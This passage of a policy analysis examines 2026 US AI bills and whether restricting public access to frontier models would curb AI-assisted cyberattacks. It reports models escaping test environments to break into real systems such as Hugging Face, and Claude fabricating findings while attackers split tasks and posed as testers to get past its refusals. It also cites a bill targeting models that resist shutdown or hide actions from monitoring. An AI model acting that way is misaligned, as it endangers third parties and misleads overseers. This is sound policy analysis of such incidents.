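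Outside organizations pressed for a stricter law. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups asked for binding government standards, independent audits of advanced models before deployment, and a continued right for states to go further. LaCasse reports that OpenAI was also lobbying for mandatory national requirements.

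By December the proposals in Congress had become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider that this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.
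- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before release and before the company's own staff could use them. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.
- A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, by the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards and would leave evaluation to independent organisations.

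The 18-month wait is a serious weakness if the concern is hacking, because OpenAI's models went from failing the Zero Energy simulation to solving it in less than six months. A regulator that opens in mid-2028 would be dealing with very different products.

The American AI Security Act is narrower and focuses on misuse. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 18 September, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small trade site. Developers would have to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release so that it could evaluate their potential for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills describes a review that would make part of the June executive order mandatory, but no power to block a release.

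Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a comprehensive plan for "catastrophic" AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to make it easier for victims of AI systems to sue developers. Such lawsuits would come after the harm, but the prospect of damages could lead a company to tighten a consumer product's filters well before any court case.

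### House bills on reports and shutdowns

A government has to know about a dangerous model before it can act on it. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a reporting bill on 25 June, while Fable 5 was offline. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary about certain events and abilities, with fines of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. Developers would have to report any ability that could "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software or infrastructure, as well as near misses, in which only luck prevented serious harm.

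Officials could not use a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. An exception lets them use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and it is broad enough that a report of strong hacking ability could lead to a restriction. The bill itself would not restrict what users can access. Moran wants the government to have "the information needed to act quickly", as quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477, in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with Moran as its only sponsor.

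Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026), they linked it to an incident that month in which an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The bill refers to user access more directly than any other proposal here. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model, end users' access to it, or suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern". After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger.

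The bill also describes milder steps, such as slowing the service, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version of the model. For example, a coding agent might no longer scan networks but still correct code. The company would have to notify users of an order as far as practicable. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

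However, this bill mainly addresses AI that escapes human control. A covered incident is one in which a model resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Tricking a chatbot into writing an exploit fits this definition poorly, although a broad reading of "unintended" might cover it. The definition also excludes structured testing. Homeland Security probably could not have used this power in June, when researchers had demonstrated a bypass but nobody had reported an attack.

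The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, would have suited that case better. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. No federal body could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by any other means, so the act would have ruled out the June export order unless the government gave a different reason for it.

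Its definition of catastrophic risk requires that the model contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If public access to hacking tools mostly led to thousands of small thefts and extortions, the total could far exceed $1 billion without any one case qualifying. A model's help with a cyber weapon also counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". This tests added capability, meaning what an attacker can do with the product that other tools don't already allow. Executive Order 14409 instead bases its threshold on what the model can do. Anthropic and the administration disagreed over the same two standards in June.

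LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led that version with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one.

### A ban on superintelligence and a rule against reckless testing

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop the technology at an earlier stage. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI that far surpasses humans and pause the development of advanced AI. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, which the magazine Reason argued in November would make some of today's AI illegal. If so, the public could lose existing products. Supporters want the ban mainly because they fear AI that nobody can control, which would be dangerous even if no member of the public used it for hacking.

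The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, concludes instead from the summer's incidents that new laws should address risks that have already been demonstrated (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026, *EFF to Lawmakers*). It argues that OpenAI could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face attack with familiar precautions, such as better isolation of the test system and closer monitoring. It proposes filling gaps in existing law to bar AI companies from taking unreasonable risks with the public's security, for example by running a test that is likely to harm others.

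The EFF's rule would let ordinary users keep all the access they have now. It would also address the Hugging Face case well, because that attack came from a developer's own test and no restriction on customers would have stopped it. The rule would do little about a customer who deliberately uses a carefully tested product to attack someone. The case for restricting the public therefore depends on showing that customers are a serious part of the problem.

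### The argument in five premises

Supporters of restriction seldom set out their whole argument. Sacks gave part of it in June when he said that a failure of Fable 5's filters would put Mythos's abilities in the wrong hands, and the bills supply other parts. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Public access to the product adds materially to attackers' power.
2. Attackers lack a close substitute for long enough to matter.
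3. A lawful authority can impose the restriction.
4. The authority or the company can restrict products selectively, stopping dangerous uses or users without stopping the rest.
5. The gain from the restriction exceeds the loss.

If all five premises hold, there is a strong case for restricting the product, but each can fail separately. The first may be false even for a model that is extremely good at hacking, because its filters work or because criminals already have something as good. The second can stop being true within months. The third concerns the restriction's legal basis, not how dangerous the model is. In a commentary, the legal research group LawAI treats it as a serious problem that the government relies on old and potentially questionable powers that give the affected company no due process, and calls for legislation as soon as possible.

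The fourth premise failed in June, when an order about foreigners shut out everyone.

The first, second and fifth premises are related, and a small calculation shows how. Let *b* be the damage per month that attackers would do with the product beyond what they could do without it, and *s* the share of that damage that the restriction prevents. Let *c* be the restriction's monthly cost to users and defenders, *T* the number of months until attackers get a close substitute, and *D* the number of months the restriction lasts. The restriction is worthwhile if

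*s* × *b* × min(*D*, *T*) > *c* × *D*,

where min(*D*, *T*) is the smaller of the two periods. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers would do an extra $40 million of damage a month, that the restriction prevents half of it, and that it costs $10 million a month. It then gains $10 million net each month. If a substitute appears after six months, the benefit stops at $120 million but the costs continue, and after a year they have used up the whole gain. A restriction can therefore be right at first and harmful later even though nothing about the product has changed, which is a good reason for expiry dates like those in the FRONTIER Act.

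The calculation leaves out a lasting benefit, because any flaws that defenders find and patch during the delay stay closed after attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic gave this reason for Project Glasswing, and the trusted-partner stage of Executive Order 14409 follows the same idea. Most of the benefit of a short restriction may therefore come after it ends, provided that defenders have the model and customers install the patches in time.

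### What each kind of restriction depends on

A ban on all public access, a filter and an identity check depend on these premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Total ban on public access | Safeguard filter | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Added power for attackers | Needed for the product as a whole | Needed only for the requests it blocks | Needed for people who would fail or avoid the check |
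| 2. No close substitute | Needed for as long as the ban lasts | Needed, but even a short lead may justify a small cost | Needed, since people who avoid the check can go elsewhere |
| 3. Lawful authority | Needed, unless developers agree to it | Needed only if a government requires the filter | Needed only if a government requires the check |
| 4. Selectivity | Hardly needed: the company must only keep the public apart from vetted users | Essential: it must tell dangerous requests from harmless ones | Essential: it must tell dangerous people from harmless ones |
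| 5. Gain exceeds loss | Must outweigh the loss of the whole product | Must outweigh the harmless requests it blocks | Must outweigh lost privacy and the exclusion of people without accepted documents |

The total ban avoids the hardest technical problem, which is deciding whether a request to test a login page comes from the site's owner or an attacker, because it blocks both. But it makes the fifth premise as hard to satisfy as possible, since people who use the model to draft letters lose access along with attackers. It also depends most heavily on the second premise. If criminals can download a comparable open-weight model, the ban does the public a great deal of harm while barely hindering the criminals.

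The argument for a filter depends mostly on the fourth premise. A perfect filter would make the fifth premise easy to defend, because only attackers would lose anything. But real filters block some legitimate requests and miss some harmful ones, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, as happened with the filter that Anthropic trained in June. A developer can install a filter without any new law, so the third premise matters only when the government wants to set the standard or force a reluctant company to meet it.

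An identity check does not reveal what a person intends to do. A criminal with no record and a valid passport passes, while a security researcher who works under a pseudonym may not. The check can still discourage misuse, because a person who has shown a passport knows that the police can find them afterwards. This deterrent works poorly against someone who has bought a stolen account or lives in a country that will not prosecute.

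## How much public access adds to attackers' power

Restricting a consumer AI product can prevent only attacks that depend on it, so the first premise is about added capability, which is how much the product adds to what attackers can already do with other available tools. Raw capability is what a model can do in a test such as Zero Energy, usually with its safeguards off. Observed use is what attackers are known to have done with a product. Both are easier to measure than added capability, but neither is a substitute for it.

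Suppose a thief wants to copy every invoice from the online shop that doesn't check whether an invoice belongs to the person requesting it. He asks a chatbot for a script that counts through the invoice numbers, and it writes one. The chatbot added almost nothing to his power, because a free model on his laptop would have written the same ten lines. This is true even though the developer's logs now contain a real case of criminal use and the chatbot's model may be able to take over the shop's whole network. The chatbot would have added a great deal if the thief had not known about the flaw and only this chatbot could have found it for him.

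Much of what AI adds is a saving in cost. A profit-seeking attacker goes after a target when *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the proceeds and *C* the cost of trying. Take a small firm from which an attacker can expect to make $500. If a skilled person's time costs $2,000, the firm is safe. If a frontier model does the work for $40, the firm becomes a target, along with thousands like it. But if an open-weight model does the work for $60, the firm is a target with or without the frontier product, and taking that product off the market protects nobody. (All the figures are invented.)

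Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "uplift" as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. In the example, that is the difference between $2,000 and $40, but the case for restricting a particular product depends on the difference between $60 and $40. A developer can't determine this second difference from its logs, because they don't record what the attacker would have done without the product.

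### Misuse that developers have detected

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored was using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of break-ins. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they divided each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then scanned networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, and a human then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes.

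Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but that figure does not measure how much of the damage depended on Claude. A well-funded state group can pay people to scan networks, and this one relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Its main contribution was plausibly to let a few people handle more targets at once. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it is unclear whether another model would have worked as well.

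In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic staff members Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave it a risk score based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Of all the users, 69% wanted help developing attack tools, chiefly malware. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network, but those users had markedly higher risk scores.

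The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. An account can also score highly without any known victim, because the score adds its three parts instead of multiplying them. People who used only the chat app, only the developer interface or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, so a rule on consumer products that covered just one of these would not single out the more dangerous users.

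Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, contains stronger evidence of added capability:

- A lone French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, among them political parties and media organisations. Claude helped to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress.
- Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took access tokens for more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.
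- A group that included two Chinese undergraduates had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

One of the students had interned at a security company, so they were not complete novices, and some of the "possible" zero-days may be false alarms. Even so, a year earlier this kind of work would have needed a team. Anthropic says none of the operations relied on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and AI made the labour cheaper.

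All of these attackers used models from the Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus families, which the Commerce Department left on sale in June. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. Fable's filters may have deterred attackers, or cheaper models may have been good enough. The absence of cases is limited evidence, because Fable 5 was public for only about two of the nine months and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

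OpenAI's records are less informative about current models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities, but the models have improved enormously since then. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, in which case each developer sees only part of it. The most skilled attackers may not appear in these records at all. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that they may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring.

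Security firms see attacks from the victim's side, whichever model the attacker used. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on the firm's casework and on observations across more than 625,000 customer organisations. It concludes, much as Anthropic does, that attackers are carrying out familiar operations faster and that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack is limited.

### Which attackers a restriction would hold back

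Unskilled attackers would lose the most from a restriction. Someone who cannot install attack software or run a model at home depends on a product that works as soon as they sign up. British officials used to doubt that such people were the main danger. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, tied the growing risk to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". But Guru and colleagues found that, among accounts Anthropic banned, a user's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match).

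However, even a lone attacker may not need an account of their own. The French-speaking activist ran the campaign for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Closing public sign-up would not have disabled a vetted company's stolen key, although fewer customers would have meant fewer keys to steal.

Criminal groups have money, specialised tools and contacts who sell stolen access. The ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys when they found them. A restriction would raise such groups' costs and perhaps slow them down. There is also some evidence that they want the models developers withhold. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracked attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, so withholding the model worked for the time being.

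Of all attackers, states can most easily replace a lost consumer product. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC said that only highly capable states would be able to exploit AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. States also use public products when convenient. Anthropic describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware each time a security product detected it. But such a group can hire programmers, run open-weight models on its own computers or get accounts under false names. Anthropic's terms already excluded Chinese companies when the Chinese group ran its 2025 campaign through Claude Code.

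Supporters of restriction are often thinking of attacks on hospitals and power grids. Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributed three-quarters of the attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over one year to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Restricting consumer products would do least against those states, but it could do more against theft and extortion by people with fewer resources.

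### The rise in attacks since September

For most of 2026, officials expected a wave of AI-assisted attacks that had not arrived. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still found no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These statements can all be true, since attackers may have started using AI without yet exploiting many more flaws in total, or news of the attacks may have taken weeks to reach the agency.

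The NCSC attributes the rise largely to attack frameworks, software originally built for security testing. The operator sets a goal, and the framework has a model plan the steps, run the tools, read the results and choose what to try next. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July that works with any model the user connects to it. The NCSC says attackers pair these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

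The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the AI agents' tools offered nothing that a typical attacker lacked. Yet it also described the frameworks as an "uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. These two assessments are consistent if AI mainly adds cheap labour.

A series of break-ins in South Korea shows how much attackers can do with simple, repetitive work. Seven financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October. The attackers had found parts of the institutions' systems that returned sensitive data, tried one identifier after another to find valid records, and repeated the queries in bulk. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, Julien Vehent (2026) argues that the ARTEX campaigns up to that point relied on mid-range open-weight models and used no frontier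 model or zero-day. He notes that when attackers run a model themselves, its developer can't stop them by closing accounts.

A later campaign is harder to classify. The security firm CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a group based in China, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days from 17 October. It confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine of them (KIberblick, *ARTEX*, 2026). CrowdStrike learned an unusual amount about the group's methods because the attackers' control server had intermittently exposed the agents' transcripts (Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek*, 2026). The agents ran mainly on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify (Trent, *ARTEX at Scale*, 2026). If the second model was an American consumer product, a restriction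 might have slowed the campaign, but the group would still have had DeepSeek.

American agencies have confirmed that the problem is widespread but have not said how large it is. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI frameworks since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical organisations around the world. It did not name victims, give a number of incidents (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026) or identify culprits (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had said that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but it did not say how many there were or how many were break-ins rather than attempts. CISA thinks the frameworks have changed the pace of attacks but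 not the technique.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports a total of 303 for September. The daily average therefore rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October. Xinhua also notes that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total may be higher.

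These are company reports, though, and their number can rise faster than the number of attacks because a single break-in at a cloud provider may affect dozens of customers, each of which has to file a report. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) cites a private survey that found a surge in breaches through outside suppliers. Companies must also report a breach within days of discovering it, but they may discover it long after it happened. AI's role is also an inference. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" AI-assisted, and News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* describes suspicions about AI developed in China, which a rule on American products would not affect.

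### How attackers got their models

To estimate what a restriction would have prevented this autumn, we would need to know the shares of attackers who used public accounts, stolen or resold access, and open-weight models. The British and American warnings don't give these shares. The individual cases suggest that a restriction's effect would have varied from one attack to another.

| Attackers | Model | Source of access | Effect of closing public sign-up |
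|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage group, 2025 | Claude | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | Would have closed this route |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Claude | Keys stolen from customers | Fewer keys to steal |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Claude | Their own accounts and victims' keys | Would have closed part of this route |
| Attackers of South Korean banks, 2026 | Open-weight models, by Vehent's account | Probably their own computers | None |
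| Vapor Panda, 2026 | DeepSeek and an unidentified model | Not known | None on DeepSeek if the rule were American |

Five cases are too few to calculate a percentage from, especially as Anthropic can discover only attackers who use Claude. Resellers complicate the count further, because some criminals who believe they are using a frontier model may be using a weaker one. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

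Even an accurate percentage would measure observed use, not how much the product adds to attackers' capability. The better test is what attackers do after they lose access. The product added little if banned attackers carry on elsewhere at the same pace, and a lot if they give up or succeed less often. The developer that bans them doesn't see their later activity, so such a study would need investigators who can track the same attackers across several companies' models.

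### Saxe's argument that no surge had followed

In June, after the government had taken Mythos and Fable offline, the security specialist Joshua Saxe argued in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that the evidence did not support a ban. He wrote that attackers could already break into most networks when they chose to, and that in his experience, testers hired to attack a company succeeded alarmingly often. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, he argued, AI tools should have caused a surge in breaches, but there had been none. He accepted that many intrusions go unnoticed, but thought a large increase would have shown up among those defenders detect.

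The argument was weaker against restricting Mythos-class models than against restricting AI in general. In June, attackers had hardly had a chance to use such a model, because the only public one, Fable 5, had been available for less than four days. The absence of a surge was good evidence about the older models that everyone could use, but little evidence about what would happen if the public kept access to the new ones.

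By the autumn, Saxe's observation was out of date, but events had supported his explanation. AI-assisted attacks did rise, in the NCSC's judgement, and Japan's figures are hard to explain without some increase in successful break-ins. But the attackers mostly used known weaknesses, as one would expect if a lack of zero-days had never held them back. They had been limited by the time it took to try every password and every forgotten server, and the frameworks eased that limit. Saxe had considered whether AI would give attackers new ways in, but its larger effect so far has been to let them try the old ones much more widely.

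The timing suggests that the rise in attacks does not justify the restriction Saxe opposed, or at least not yet. Attacks increased in the months after ARTEX appeared, and the attackers often used cheap, open models, so much of this activity would have continued even if the best American consumer products had been withdrawn. However, resold access to commercial models accounts for an unknown part of the rise, and criminals may take months to learn to use a stronger model, which would delay any effect of the summer's releases. Saxe wrote that locking down a frontier model might someday make sense, provided that the decision rested on evidence.

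### Attacks that began in developers' own tests

Some of the best-known AI attacks of 2026 happened while models were being tested, with no criminal involved. In July, an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, and that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

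No rule about customers could have prevented these incidents, but they have some limited relevance to the first premise. They provide evidence of raw capability against real systems, which AISI's simulations cannot, but they don't show what a member of the public can do through a filtered product. They also show a risk of laws that would require more testing before release. Evaluators learn most about a model's hacking ability when they switch off its safeguards and give it tools, but unless the model is well isolated, each such test is another chance for it to reach a system outside the laboratory.

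## How long a restriction keeps the capability scarce

Even if a product makes attackers much more capable, withdrawing it protects people only until attackers can get something equally good. The second premise is that finding a substitute takes long enough to matter. Attackers can use another company's closed model (one whose weights the developer does not release), download an open-weight model, or put a weaker model in a better harness.

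### Rival closed models

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, no model that outsiders had tested could match it at hacking. On 30 April, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It averaged 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That difference is too small to rank the two, but both scored far above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%). GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, as the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. A publicly available model had therefore matched the original Mythos Preview within about three weeks, though Anthropic's newer version pulled ahead again in May.

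The Decoder reports that AISI thinks hacking skill is emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, every company competing to build the best coding agent will end up with models that can hack, whether or not it trains them to.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) treat the April result, which included completing The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, as the strongest evidence that restricting one model gains little time. They are right about a rule that names a single company's product, as the June order did, but their argument is less convincing against a rule that covers every model above some level of ability. OpenAI can put filters on GPT-5.5, close accounts or withdraw the model, and a government can require it to. Nobody can do that with a model that people have already downloaded, so under a general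 rule, how long the capability stays scarce depends mainly on open-weight models.

### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score, finding the first closed model that reached it, and counting the time between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) did this for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks and simulated networks. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, assessed GLM-5.2 separately. The research group Epoch AI compares models on general ability and on a cyber index, and collects the results on its page *Open-weight models*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index to calculate the lag to the day.

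| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out |

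Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro as of 3 December. A lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the lag at release is a better guide to how long a restriction would keep a capability scarce. For hacking, the lag at release is roughly four to seven months.

The lag has shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. But closed models also improve faster now, so each month of lag represents more progress. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the months as fewer but "denser". AISI's growth estimates give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If the length of hacking task that a model can complete doubles every 8 months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every 4.7 months,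 a lag of 4 to 7 months makes them 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. By this measure open-weight models have not narrowed the gap, although attackers wait less time for any given level of skill.

Some tests show no lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained the model specifically for such work by letting it practise in controlled environments. It trailed both models on a test of writing exploits. Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months combines several tests and is probably more accurate, but an attacker who only needs to find flaws may not have to wait that long.

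Price also matters, because much of what AI offers attackers is cheaper labour. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one full-length attempt to hack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was worse at the task, but an attacker could make many more attempts with it for the same money.

The largest open-weight models are still too big for a home computer, so an attacker has to rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Its data come from general tests on which the best model scored 52%, so they are weak evidence of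 how soon a laptop could run an attack on a hardened network. They suggest that attackers who want to leave no trace with a hosting company will have to wait longer than others, but not for many years.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the open-weight model that has come closest to the frontier on hacking, although its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, tried to prevent that. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was weak at exploits. In July, government testers gave it 41 tasks that required making a program run code of the attacker's choosing. It completed none, while the most capable US models completed about 20, according to Forkast. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the US models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

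One possible reason for K3's weakness is that K3 was trained partly on competing models' answers, a practice called distillation. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so Claude's public answers would contain few examples of them. If this explanation is correct, a filter on a consumer product also keeps the capability from competitors who would give it away. However, the evidence is circumstantial, and K3's weakness did not last.

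K3.1 Pro is the same model with much more post-training, the stage at which a developer refines a trained model, partly by rewarding it for completing tasks. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit flaws rise steadily during this stage. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks among the thousands the model practised. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

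Moonshot then measured the difference on its own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

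The removal therefore cut the improvement over K3 by about a sixth, and even that may overstate its effect. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests the test had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, the released model failed two more tasks than the other version, which could easily be chance. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

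AISI has since tested the released K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, just under five months later. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, so this gap measures how long that kind of restriction kept its capability from becoming widely available. Neither model completed the hardest network, and by then OpenAI's newest models had solved Zero Energy. Restricting those models would start a new wait before open-weight models caught up.

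AISI tests closed models with their safeguards off, but the public uses them with safeguards on, so the order of the models may even be reversed for a member of the public. An attacker may well prefer an unfiltered download that matches the frontier of June to a filtered product from November.

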